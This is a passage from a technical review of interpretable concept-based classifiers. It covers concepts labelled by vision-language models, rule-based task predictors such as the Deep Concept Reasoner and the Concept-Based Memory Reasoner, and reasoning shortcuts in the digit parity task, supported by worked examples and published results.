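The paper also contends that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete, whether or not it leaks. This seems to confuse explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct one. The hard models on PartImageNet compute their answers entirely from the listed concepts, so those concepts explain every answer, including the wrong ones, but not what the animal really is. The practical argument still holds, since hardly anyone would want a transparent classifier that is wrong nine times out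 of ten. But a user who accepts benign leakage can no longer trace the whole answer to the concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign and describe CUB as a dataset with an incomplete list of concepts. They also say researchers should identify the source of extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. This seems right, and the results for blurred parts suggest that the condition often isn't met. If a concept's value barely changes when the evidence for it is removed, there is little reason to consider the extra information a harmless supplement to the concept.

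### Concepts labelled by other models

In the work described so far, people supplied the labels. Human labelling is expensive, so many newer concept models get their labels from *vision-language models*, which process both pictures and text. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. One measures how similar the vision-language model's internal representation of a picture is to its representation of a phrase such as "the object is orange". The other asks the model directly whether the object is orange.

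The resulting labels can be very poor. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested CLIP, a widely used model of the similarity type, on the 312 original bird attributes. They measured how often a picture with an attribute scores higher than one without it, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP reached 54% to 57%, compared with 86% to 88% for a predictor trained on human labels. On photographs of scenes, where the attributes are less specialised, CLIP reached 73% to 75% and the trained predictor 95%.

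Classifiers built on these scores nevertheless identified birds about as well as those built on the trained predictor. The most accurate configuration in Panousis and Marcos's tables used CLIP and identified species with 83.2% accuracy. By their figures, it treated about 51 attributes as present in each picture, but only about eight matched the human labels. The model that best matched those labels used the trained predictor and reached 77.5% accuracy with about 11 attributes, of which about six matched. Wrong attributes can still be useful because each of CLIP's 312 similarity scores is a measurement of the picture, and a linear layer can learn to recognise species from these measurements, whatever attributes the scores are named after.

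Ordinary concept accuracy obscures this problem. In two pictures that Panousis and Marcos present, people had marked 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes as present, so a model that called every attribute absent would be right about 90% of the time in both. Panousis and Marcos therefore prefer *precision*, the share of the attributes a model marks as present that really are present.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues tested vision-language models on redness, a simpler concept than bird attributes, using copies of a handwritten digit with progressively more red. For CLIP, they measured the similarity between each copy and the word "red". They showed Moondream2 and Qwen2 pairs of copies side by side and asked which was redder, taking the majority of three replies. This tests concept alignment as they define it, which only requires a model to put the copies in the right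 order.

None of the three models produced the correct order, and they disagreed with one another in most cases. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answers when the two pictures switched sides, so their answers did not define a consistent order. The test covers one colour on artificial images, and a side-by-side question isn't quite how most concept models obtain labels. But redness is one of the simplest visual concepts, so these failures are a reason to check machine-made labels for harder ones.

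Barbiero and colleagues then corrected the ranking produced by Moondream2, the model that had made the most errors, without retraining it. They made a series of reference images, sorted them by redness and stored the model's internal representation of each. To rank a new image, they found the reference with the most similar representation and used its place in the series. This gave a perfect ranking, so the part of Moondream2 that processes images had recorded the redness correctly, and the errors probably arose when the model produced its answer from this information. The method requires someone to put the references in order, which is trivial for redness on a computer but would take an expert for the severity of a lesion.

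Debole and colleagues use a similar idea for ordinary concepts. Experts label a small part of the dataset, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the concepts in the remaining pictures from labelled pictures with similar internal representations. It also estimates the uncertainty of each value, which helps choose the concepts to label next. With expert labels for as little as 1% of the data, this produced more accurate concepts than a vision-language model alone.

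Other methods find concepts by searching for recurring patterns in a network's internal representations, and name them afterwards, if at all. Accuracy can't be measured without labels, so Alshami and colleagues tested whether each discovered concept stands for one thing or several. One of their measures uses a vision-language model to describe the image regions that activate a concept most, then calculates how varied the descriptions are. The other checks whether the regions form visually separate groups. All the models' concepts scored as very mixed on the description-based measure, but several models did much better on the visual one. When 45 people judged 60 of the concepts, their ratings correlated at 0.51 with the visual measure and 0.18 with the description-based one. Even a visually consistent concept can be given the wrong name. If its strongest examples are all pictures of crows'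 heads, it could stand for "black", "beak" or "crow".

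## Logic rules learned over concepts

A linear task predictor can't express a rule such as "yes if exactly one of two concepts is present", however good the concepts are. A logic rule can, and one with three conditions is easier to read than a column of weights. Researchers have therefore built models that learn rules over concepts and end in a symbolic layer. Two of them, the Deep Concept Reasoner and the Concept-Based Memory Reasoner, use a neural network to decide which rule applies to an input, so a user's ability to predict their answers depends mostly on that network.

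### Concept embeddings

The Deep Concept Reasoner starts from concept embeddings, which Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced to keep concept models accurate when concept labels are scarce or incomplete. A single number per concept leaves little room for anything the list omits, so their encoder gives each concept a vector. If p is the concept's probability, the mixture of "present" and "absent" vectors described in the previous section is

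embedding = p × present + (1 − p) × absent.

Suppose, for one photograph of the junction, the ambulance concept has p = 0.4, a "present" vector of (2.0, 0.5) and an "absent" vector of (−1.0, 1.5). The embedding is (0.2, 1.1). A photograph taken at night could have the same p and a very different embedding, because the encoder computes both vectors from the image.

Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero reported that their model matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary networks and gained more from concept interventions than standard bottlenecks did. They also described the vectors as interpretable. But a year later, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, pointed out in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) that the individual numbers in a vector such as [2.3, 0.3, −3.5, …] for "yellow" have no clear meaning.

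Putting a simple classifier on top of the vectors doesn't solve this. A decision tree might split on whether the second number for "ambulance" is above 1, but a passenger can't check that by looking at the street. Logistic regression has the same problem and also needs far more weights. For 112 bird concepts and 200 species, a linear layer would have 22,400 weights with one number per concept, but 358,400 with 16.

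### A new rule for every input

The Deep Concept Reasoner keeps the vectors but uses them only to write a rule. It then evaluates the rule on the concepts' probabilities, which Barbiero and colleagues call truth degrees. For each possible answer, the system takes three steps:

1. A small network reads each concept's vector and returns a sign s, which is 1 if the rule requires the concept and 0 if the rule requires its absence.
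2. Another network reads the vectors and returns a relevance r for each concept, which is 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and 0 if the rule ignores it.
3. A fixed formula joins the relevant conditions with AND and computes how true the whole rule is.

The networks can also return values between 0 and 1, so the last step uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. In the version that Barbiero and colleagues used, AND takes the smallest of its inputs, OR takes the largest, and NOT x is 1 − x. For a concept with truth degree c, the condition has the value

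m = min(max(1 − s, c), max(1 − c, s)),

and the rule has the value

y = the smallest max(1 − r, m) over all concepts.

The formulas simplify when s and r are 0 or 1. If s = 1, then m = c, and if s = 0, then m = 1 − c. If r = 0, the concept contributes a 1, which can't lower the minimum, so the concept doesn't affect the result.

In the braking example from the first section, the encoder gave 0.4 for the ambulance, 0.9 for the green light and 0.1 for the pedestrian. Suppose the networks return the signs 0, 1 and 0 for the answer "drive on", and a relevance of 1 for all three concepts. The rule is then

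drive on ⇔ NOT ambulance AND green light AND NOT pedestrian,

and its value is min(0.6, 0.9, 0.9) = 0.6. A rule of this form can't list several alternative reasons for braking, but it only has to give the reason that matters in this image. If the networks return "brake ⇔ ambulance", that rule has a value of 0.4, and the car drives on.

Other versions of fuzzy logic multiply the values instead, which would give 0.486, as in the probabilistic circuit. With the minimum, only the lowest value counts, so raising the pedestrian's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 would leave the result at 0.6.

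### Results against logistic regression and trees

Barbiero and colleagues compared the Deep Concept Reasoner with logistic regression and decision trees trained on the same truth degrees. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a positive example above a negative one. The Deep Concept Reasoner's largest advantage, up to about 25%, came on two tasks where the truth degrees lack much of the necessary information.

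In one of these tasks, Dot, each input encodes two arrows. Two concepts record whether each arrow points the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the task is to decide whether the two arrows point the same way as each other. The other task uses photographs of celebrities. The models were trained on three facial attributes and tested on three, only one of which was the same. Logistic regression and decision trees were then close to guessing, as expected when the attributes in their input columns change.

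They also tested how quickly a model's confidence in its answer falls when they flip the concepts it relies on most. Lower confidence in the table is better because it means the explanation identified the concepts that mattered. XOR is the "exactly one of two" task, Trigonometry has three concepts, and Mutagenicity is the task of predicting whether a molecule causes mutations.

| Task | Confidence: Deep Concept Reasoner | Confidence: tree | Confidence: logistic regression | Conditions per rule: Deep Concept Reasoner | Conditions per rule: tree |
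|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.344 | 0.339 | 0.992 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Trigonometry | 0.255 | 0.395 | 0.451 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Dot | 0.394 | 0.443 | 0.530 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.705 | 0.185 | 0.347 | 13.6 | 4.8 |

Most of the confidence figures have intervals of about ±0.4, so only the largest gaps are meaningful. Logistic regression does badly on XOR, presumably because no weighted sum of the concepts fits the task and its answer therefore hardly depends on them. On Mutagenicity, the tree's predictions are easier to overturn and its rules are much shorter. On the other three tasks, the Deep Concept Reasoner's rules include every available concept, so the relevance network excluded none.

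The most impressive result is on adding two handwritten digits. The researchers trained the system on pairs of images and their sums, but didn't give it the digit labels or the rules of addition. It reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules. The rules it produced for 10,000 training examples included all 100 correct ones, such as "the sum is 17 if the first digit is 9 and the second is 8", and one wrong rule, which occurred once. Because the concepts had no labels, the researchers had to match them to digits by hand. They also added a second classifier that received only the concept values, since otherwise the network could have encoded the digits' identity in the vectors instead.

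### Why a readable rule may be unpredictable

A user sees each rule only after the networks have generated it. For the same three truth degrees as before, the networks could also return "brake ⇔ green light AND NOT pedestrian". Its value is min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9, so the car brakes. An engineer would recognise this rule as absurd but couldn't have predicted it from the concepts, because the signs and relevances depend on the vectors. Training discourages such a rule only if it gives a wrong answer.

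The model therefore fails concept-prediction dependency, the premise that the concept values should determine the output. The Dot results are good evidence that this happens in practice. A tree can represent every function of two yes-or-no concepts, so a system that clearly outperforms it must give different answers to some inputs with nearly the same concept values. The rule then lists those values even though the vectors determined the answer.

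Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the system's global behaviour "may not be directly interpretable". To address this, they collect the rules from the training data, as they did for addition, and join them with OR. This works well when the concepts determine the answer, as two digits determine their sum, but if the concepts leave the answer open, the same conditions can appear under opposite answers.

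Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) designed their model around this objection in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, although Barbiero was again a co-author. If a system generates a new rule for every input, nobody can inspect its behaviour before use or add an expert's rule to it. In their digit-addition experiment, replacing all predicted digits with the true ones raised the Deep Concept Reasoner's accuracy only from 90.7% to 94.1%. The true digits determine the sum, so the remaining errors must come from the rules generated in the hidden step.

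### A fixed rulebook

The Concept-Based Memory Reasoner learns a small set of rules, called the rulebook, during training and keeps it afterwards. In each rule, a concept is required, forbidden or irrelevant. Three concepts allow 3³ = 27 rules, but a rulebook contains only a few. Debot and colleagues allowed between 3 and 20 per answer.

For a new input, the concept encoder predicts the concepts, and another network, the *selector*, gives each rule k a weight wₖ. The weights add up to 1, and the system computes

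probability of "yes" = w₁ × rule 1 + w₂ × rule 2 + …,

where each rule is 1 if it is true for the predicted concepts and 0 if it is false. Debot and colleagues used hard concepts in their experiments to prevent leakage through the exact probabilities.

Suppose the rulebook for "brake" contains three rules:

- Rule 1: a pedestrian is crossing.
- Rule 2: an ambulance is approaching.
- Rule 3: the light is not green.

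When a pedestrian crosses at a green light and there is no ambulance, only rule 1 is true. If the selector gives rule 1 a weight of 0.8, the probability of braking is 80%. If the weight is only 0.3, the car drives on.

Training also encourages rules to resemble the examples that select them. For a positive example, each condition that matches the concept's value multiplies an extra training score by 1, each irrelevant concept by 0.5, and each wrong condition by 0. If the selector uses one rule for all pedestrians who cross at a green light, with or without an ambulance, the ambulance becomes irrelevant. But "green light" stays in the rule because the light was green every time, even though its colour is no reason to brake for a pedestrian. The rules therefore describe typical cases and can contain conditions that the answer doesn't need.

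This can make the rules very long. One rule for the sooty albatross requires 19 of the 112 concepts to be present and the other 93 to be absent, so it nearly copies the species' row in the concept table. The encoder got about 86% of concept values right in this experiment, which leaves roughly 16 wrong per photograph. A single wrong value makes such a rule false, whereas in a linear layer the other concepts could still outweigh the mistake.

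### What users can verify before use

Because the rulebook is fixed, a program can check a property for every combination of concept values and every choice of rule. In the braking example, there are 8 × 3 = 24 cases. One property to check is that the car never brakes when the light is green and nobody is approaching or crossing. All three rules are false in that situation, so the property holds whichever rule the selector chooses.

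The more important property, that the car always brakes for a pedestrian, fails the check. If the selector chooses rule 2 when a pedestrian is crossing and there is no ambulance, the car drives on. A fixed rulebook can guarantee "yes" only where every rule is true, but it can guarantee "no" wherever every rule is false. An engineer could therefore train the model to predict "drive on" instead of "brake". If every rule for driving on requires that no pedestrian is crossing, the car can't drive on when the encoder detects one.

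Debot and colleagues verified that, in digit addition, the model never treats one image as two digits at once. For celebrity photographs, they used a rulebook with 12 concepts to confirm that the model never labels a bald person as having wavy hair.

In the same rulebook, two of the three rules for "male" require the person to be neither bald nor blond, and the third requires the person to be both bald and blond and to have ten other attributes. In practice, the model can't classify a bald man or a blond man as male. Few of the people in the photographs are bald, so misclassifying bald men would barely lower the model's accuracy, but anyone who reads the rules can see the mistake. Users can also correct it by making a concept irrelevant in a rule or adding rules of their own.

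Debot and colleagues tested such rule additions by giving the model too few rules for digit addition. The model therefore learned a single rule for the sum 3 that covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. When they added a rule for 1 + 2 during training, the learned rule narrowed to 3 + 0.

Verification applies to the concepts as the encoder predicts them. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the rule that forbids driving on will not prevent an accident.

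### What the selector still hides

The selector is a neural network that normally reads the image as well as the concepts' surroundings, so the fixed rulebook doesn't determine the answer. Debot and colleagues prove that their model, whatever concepts it uses, can match any yes-or-no neural classifier. The proof uses three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept, and one that forbids every concept. At least one rule is true and at least one is false for any concept values, so the selector can produce either answer. Debot and colleagues note that the selector then becomes a proxy for the answer.

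Their celebrity model learned this when they gave it only one concept, whether the person has a five o'clock shadow. For each of three answers, "black hair", "male" and "wavy hair", it had an always-true rule, a rule requiring the shadow and a rule forbidding it. The model remained highly accurate, but the rules no longer explained anything, as they acknowledge.

The problem is less obvious with longer rulebooks. In one version of digit addition, Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for 0 and 1. The rulebook then contained the same rule, "one digit is 3 and no other listed digit is present", for both the sum 3 and the sum 4. The concept values for 0 + 3 and 1 + 3 are identical, so only the selector can distinguish them. In a model that classifies restaurant reviews, a review with bad food, no mention of noise, and neither good service nor good ambience satisfied both a rule for "positive"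 and a rule for "negative".

The table compares the models' accuracy. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for birds, which are ROC AUC scores on ten species. Guessing gives an ROC AUC of 50.

| Task predictor | Adding digits | Adding digits, 0 and 1 not listed | Faces | Birds | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| Decision tree | 96.7 | 77.6 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 83.2 |
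| Boosted trees | 96.7 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 63.0 | 83.8 |
| Small neural network | 97.4 | 72.5 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 83.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 92.4 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 57.0 | 83.3 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.7 | 92.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 |
| Memory Reasoner | 97.3 | 94.7 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 85.1 |
| Black box without concepts | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 88.7 |

The linear layer's zeros result partly from the set-up, which required it to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the 19 possible sums and get all of them right. For the sum 1, it would have to accept 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 but reject 0 + 0 and 1 + 1, which no weighted sum can do. Chen and colleagues' linear bottleneck, which picks the sum with the highest score, reached 98.6% on digit addition. For digits a and b, giving each sum t the score 2t(a + b) − t² solves the task exactly, because this score is highest when t = a + b.

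The Memory Reasoner beats the decision tree by almost 14 percentage points on faces, while the tree beats the linear layer by less than one. Even a small neural network reaches just 50.3% when it receives only the hard concepts. The Memory Reasoner's advantage must therefore come from the selector, which acts as a side channel from the image to the answer. In another experiment, Debot and colleagues copied a decision tree's rules into the rulebook and prevented the model from learning any others. The model was still more accurate than the tree, again because of the selector.

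The Deep Concept Reasoner had access to the same kind of extra information but did worse than the linear layer on faces and no better than guessing on birds, so its advantage in the earlier experiments depends on the task and the set-up. *CLMN* (2025) describes a language model with similar networks for sign and relevance, and says that a classifier based on its rules alone would perform badly because it would make little use of the underlying feature vectors.

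The Memory Reasoner becomes more predictable if its selector reads only the predicted concepts, because the answer then depends on those concepts alone. However, the user still needs to know how the selector responds to them, and the model can no longer make up for missing concepts. When Debot and colleagues made this change for ordinary digit addition, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 97.3% to 100%.

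### Rules that predict other concepts

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, June 2025) extended the rulebook to the concepts themselves. In its Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner, a neural network predicts a few *source concepts* directly from the image, and rules predict the others. A learned ordering prevents circular rules, such as inferring A from B and B from A.

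If a rule infers "danger ahead" from "pedestrian crossing", a passenger who corrects the prediction of "pedestrian crossing" can also correct "danger ahead". In the experiments, correcting some concepts improved predictions of others far more than it did in a network that predicts each concept separately. Users can also check relations between concepts before using the model, for example whether it can ever predict "white wings" for a bird with black wings.

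The model learned rules such as "black throat if not yellow throat", "engines if four wheels" and "hooves if long neck". None of them is generally true. Plenty of birds, for example, have a white throat. Debot and colleagues accept such rules because, for each image, only the rule the selector chooses has to give the right result.

The paper's proof shows how much the model leaves to the selector. With just two opposite rules, such as "danger if pedestrian" and "danger if no pedestrian", the selector can make "danger" true or false whatever the value of "pedestrian", because one rule is always true and the other false. Correcting the value of "pedestrian" may also change which rule the selector chooses, so the user can't tell from the rulebook alone how the correction will affect "danger". The paper describes the model's predictions as interpretable for both concepts and answers. This is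 accurate once the selector has chosen the rules, but how it chooses a rule for each inferred concept is hidden.

### Logic gates below a linear layer

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) inserts a layer of logic gates between the concepts and an ordinary linear layer, without using a selector. Each gate combines two concepts using an operation such as AND, OR, "exactly one" or "if … then". For each gate, training learns a weight for each of the 16 possible operations on two yes-or-no values. The linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the gates' outputs for each answer.

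On the bird dataset, their model reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for a linear layer on soft concepts, 72.6% for a small neural network and 63.6% for a linear layer on hard concepts. With 250 gates, its last layer had 250 × 200 = 50,000 weights, fewer than the 62,400 in their linear model with 312 concepts. On small artificial tasks with known logic, the gates recovered the logic without errors. For "exactly one of two", a single gate needed 16 parameters, while the Deep Concept Reasoner needed 180 and a longer formula made of AND, OR and NOT.

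The gates in a trained bird model are harder to interpret than these examples suggest. A gate outputs the largest of its 16 weighted results, so the operation that determines its output can change from one bird to the next. A label such as "exactly one" names only the operation that usually determines the output. Some operations are also easy to misread. One gate for the ringed kingfisher represents "if the wings are spotted, the upperparts are black". In logic, such a statement is true of every bird without spotted wings, so the gate can raise the kingfisher's score for birds that look nothing like it.

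Several results make it doubtful that the extra accuracy comes from meaningful logic. Choosing the pairs of concepts at random worked as well as learning them. Adding a second layer of gates, which allows richer rules, lowered bird accuracy from 81.6% to 77.6%, and adding a third lowered it to 58.8%. Most importantly, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 47.2% when Vemuri and colleagues raised the weight on the concept error from 0.01 to 0.1. The model works best when its concept values are relatively free to differ from the labels, but that freedom also encourages leakage. The linear layer on soft concepts may have benefited from the same freedom, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the gates.

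### Rules compared with weights

The clearest advantage of rules is that they can represent interactions in a form that people can read. "Exactly one of these two concepts" is much easier to understand than the weights of a small neural network that computes the same thing. A linear model can also represent such interactions if someone adds products of concepts to it. For two concepts a and b, each of the 16 logic operations has the form

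k₀ + k₁a + k₂b + k₃ab,

with "exactly one", for instance, being a + b − 2ab. If each gate settles on one operation, a linear layer over gates is therefore a linear model with pair terms, like the additive models with heat maps in the second section. The logical names may be easier to read than the coefficients, but they don't make a sum of 250 gates any shorter.

When concepts don't interact, rules and weights can describe exactly the same behaviour, as the two versions of the braking model in the first section do. The rule is quicker to read, and the weights give a score showing how far each case is from the threshold.

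Rules aren't necessarily easier to verify either. For a linear yes-or-no model with hard concepts, one can find the lowest possible score in a given situation by including every negative contribution and omitting every optional positive one. When a pedestrian is crossing, the braking model's lowest score is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so it always brakes. This one line of arithmetic establishes the property that the Memory Reasoner's three rules couldn't guarantee. A decision tree allows a similar check, one leaf at a time.

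Functional transparency therefore depends more on how a model applies its rules than on whether it has them. If the model applies a short, fixed list of rules to hard concepts in the same way every time, a user can predict its answers and work out the effect of changing a rule. If a network uses the image to choose the rule, the user can still read the reason for each decision and sometimes exclude certain mistakes, but can't predict the answer from the concepts. In that case, the simple linear model is easier to predict, at least when it uses few concepts.

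## A known rule over wrongly learned concepts: the digit parity task

A fixed rule over concepts is as easy to follow as a task predictor can be, but the meanings of the concepts may not match their names. In the digit parity task, one can calculate how severe this mismatch can be. A model receives two images of handwritten digits and predicts whether the sum of the digits is odd. Its developers build in the rule, so the task predictor has nothing to learn. The concepts are the two digits, which a neural network has to learn from examples that contain only the images and the final answer.

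Such a network can answer every question correctly while misreading every digit. Suppose it reads each digit d as 9 − d. Given a 3 and an 8, it reads 6 and 1, adds them to get 7, and answers "odd". This is correct because the true sum, 11, is also odd. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a network that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1.

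| Digits shown | True sum | Read as 9 − d | Sum | Read as 0 or 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 11 (odd) | 6, 1 | 7 (odd) | 1, 0 | 1 (odd) |
| 4, 6 | 10 (even) | 5, 3 | 8 (even) | 0, 0 | 0 (even) |
| 7, 5 | 12 (even) | 2, 4 | 6 (even) | 1, 1 | 2 (even) |

Both are reasoning shortcuts. A user who asks for an explanation gets a flawless calculation about digits that are not in the images.

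### Counting the relabellings

Write α(d) for the value the network returns when it sees the digit d. Assume that one shared encoder reads each image separately, that it returns the same value for every image of a given digit, and that training covers all 100 ordered pairs of digits. The answers are all correct if α(a) + α(b) has the same parity as a + b for every a and b. This means that α(a) − a and α(b) − b are either both even or both odd, so the network must keep the parity of every digit or flip the parity of every digit. Either way, each of the ten digits has five possible values, and the number of relabellings that solve the task is

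2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250.

Only one of them is correct. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would read a given digit correctly 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In that case a perfect score on the task would be no evidence that the network can read digits.

More data of the same kind doesn't exclude more relabellings, because the nine pairs 0 and 1, 1 and 2, up to 8 and 9 already exclude every one that the full set of 100 pairs excludes. But the number of relabellings left depends heavily on using the same encoder for each image. With a different encoder for each image, it rises to 2 × 5²⁰, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁴. With a single encoder that takes both images as input, it rises to 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, because the encoder could map each pair to any of the 50 pairs whose sum has the same parity.

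*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives an example of such a joint encoder in a task that supplies the sum itself. The network reads every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2. A shared encoder couldn't do this, because it would have to give both images in 5 + 5 the same value.

For smaller sets of digits, Bortolotti and colleagues publish counts about twice as high as this formula gives. For four digits, they find 63 wrong solutions, while the formula gives 31. They probably also count solutions that swap the positions of the two images.

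### Reusing the concepts

The errors appear when someone uses the same encoder for addition. The network that reads d as 9 − d returns 18 minus the true sum, so it is right only for the ten pairs that add to 9. The network that reads digits as 0 or 1 is right for four pairs out of 100 and never returns a sum above 2.

Concept interventions can also fail. When the first network reads 3 and 8 as 6 and 1, a user may notice the first mistake and change the 6 to a 3. The rule then adds 3 and 1, which changes the answer from odd, which was correct, to even.

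*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning shortcuts, describes a more dangerous version. A car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light, and its encoder has learned to confuse the two. The car still stops whenever it should. But if a developer then puts the encoder into an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might fail to stop for pedestrians.

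Someone with a few labelled images could repair the 9 − d network by working out which digit each of its values stands for (its "6" means three, for example) and renaming the values. This works for only 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 of the relabellings, those that keep all ten digits distinct. Renaming can't repair the network that returns only 0 and 1, because it gives the same output for a 3 and a 7.

The parity task also helps explain why Barbiero and colleagues require a sound translation in addition to inference equivariance. A user who looks at the two images and applies the rule will correctly predict the model's answer for all 100 pairs, so comparing final answers doesn't reveal the wrongly learned concepts. The translation fails because an image of a 3 satisfies the model's term "6" but not the user's word "six".

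### Why training accepts a wrong relabelling

DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, is the best-known system for models with given rules. Its encoder returns a probability for each possible digit. The program then adds up the probabilities of all digit pairs that lead to a given answer:

P(odd) = Σ P(first digit = a) × P(second digit = b), over all a and b with an odd sum.

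Suppose the encoder gives the odd digits a total probability of 0.9 for the first image and 0.2 for the second. The probability of an odd sum is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. How the encoder divides the 0.9 among 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 doesn't affect this result. Moving all of it from 3 to 7 changes neither the answer nor the training error, so training doesn't steer the encoder toward the right digit.

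Other systems use the rule differently. The Semantic Loss turns it into a penalty during training, Logic Tensor Networks translate it into fuzzy logic, and Abductive Learning works backwards from the answer to digits that would explain it. But all of them give the answer the rule requires when the encoder is certain of its concepts. As Marconato and colleagues explain, the systems therefore share the same shortcuts that assign each digit a single value. They can differ on shortcuts that spread probability over several values.

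Asking for the sum instead of its parity removes the problem under the same assumptions. Two images of the digit d must give α(d) + α(d) = 2d, so α(d) = d. In the parity task, two equal digits always give an even sum, so these pairs do not constrain α.

### Learning the rule together with the concepts

If the model also has to learn the rule, its values start out as arbitrary symbols, so renaming them consistently does no harm. Bortolotti and colleagues define a model as having the *intended semantics* if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and renaming, and its rule reverses these changes before computing the right answer. Any other model that fits the training data perfectly has taken a *joint reasoning shortcut*, and its concepts, its rule, or both may be wrong.

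A learned rule leaves more room for such errors. In the parity task, any encoder that never gives an odd and an even digit the same symbol can be paired with a table of answers that works. There are 833,763,690 such encoders for ten digits and ten symbols, and only 10! = 3,628,800 of them keep all the digits apart. Bortolotti and colleagues count combinations of encoder and rule and find about 111,000 joint shortcuts for four digits, compared with 63 shortcuts when the rule is given. For eight digits the figures are about 5 × 10²⁰ and 262,000. Most of the additional solutions differ only in parts of the rule that the encoder never uses. Without these duplicates, the number of joint shortcuts falls to about 127 for four digits and 4.2 million for eight.

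They also prove that training recovers both concepts and rule, up to renaming, under four conditions:

- Each input determines its true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
- The model can't become more certain of an answer by dividing its probability between concept values that lead to different answers.
- No joint shortcut that assigns definite values fits the training data.

The first two conditions concern the task, and clear images of digits meet them. The third concerns the task predictor. DeepProbLog meets it, but a linear layer does so only if its weights make its answers nearly certain. Parity fails the fourth condition, while addition meets it even with a learned rule. If an encoder gave 3 and 5 the same symbol, no table could give different answers for 3 + 4 and 5 + 4.

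The theorem applies to models that fit the data perfectly, which real training may not achieve. In one of the paper's experiments, a concept bottleneck learned addition without a term that encourages it to use all its symbols. It got 98% of the sums right but only 80% of the digits, and its learned rule scored 42% when given the true digits.

### What the experiments found

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six models on addition and parity without digit labels. DeepProbLog was given the rule, and the others had to learn it. The concept bottleneck's last layer had weights for pairs of digits, because weights for single digits can't express parity. Deep Symbolic Learning learned a table of answers, and the self-explaining network also had to reconstruct the images. Before scoring the symbols, the researchers matched each model's symbols to the digits they fitted best. The table gives the percentages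 of correct answers and digits, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Rule | Addition: answers | Addition: digits | Parity: answers | Parity: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | given | 98 | 99 | 99 | 47 |
| Concept bottleneck | learned | 98 | 99 | 90 | 21 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | learned | 96 | 98 | 94 | 20 |
| The same, with probabilistic logic | learned | 90 | 93 | 99 | 22 |
| Ensemble of the probabilistic version | learned | 81 | 87 | 99 | 28 |
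| Self-explaining network | learned | 97 | 84 | 99 | 53 |

The results fit the theory well. On addition, most models learned the digits about as well as the sums. On parity, no model read much more than half of the digits correctly, although five of the six got at least 94% of the answers right. The learned parity rules were no better than chance on the true digits.

Both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning typically used only two of their ten symbols for parity, one for odd digits and one for even digits. Two symbols can match at most two digits, which explains the scores of about 20%. Only 90 of the 833,763,690 possible encoders use just two symbols, so the solutions found in training are not a random sample. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn the simplest function that fits.

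Similar failures occurred in a task with rendered scenes of two to four objects, where a logical formula over shape, colour, material and size determines the class. DeepProbLog and two models with learned rules had F1 scores of 0.99 for the class but only 0.19 to 0.25 for the concepts.

In a biased version of the parity task, the training data contained no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can fit these data by reading each digit as 0 or 1 and subtracting the second from the first. On the missing pairs this gives −1, which isn't a valid answer. The table shows the F1 scores for a concept bottleneck's answers with different kinds of additional labels. Labels for the rule are true digit pairs with their correct answers, given directly to the task predictor.

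| Additional labels | Kinds of pairs seen in training | Missing kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Digits and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Labels for the digits alone were not enough because the model could still learn the wrong rule.

### Remedies

For the original task with a given rule, one can calculate how many relabellings each remedy would leave if it worked perfectly.

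| Addition to training | Relabellings left |
|---|---|
| None | 19,531,250 |
| Labels for one digit | 1,953,125 |
| Labels for five digits | 3,125 |
| Labels for all ten digits | 1 |
| No two digits may share a value | 28,800 |
| No shared values, and labels for one digit | 2,880 |
| The sum as a second task | 1 |

Concept labels work best in practice too. Bortolotti and colleagues added labels for two digits at a time to models that also learned the parity rule, and both the concepts and the rule improved. According to Marconato and colleagues, concept labels have prevented all shortcuts in arithmetic tasks and in tasks with simple objects, but not in BDD-OIA, a driving task with real dashcam images.

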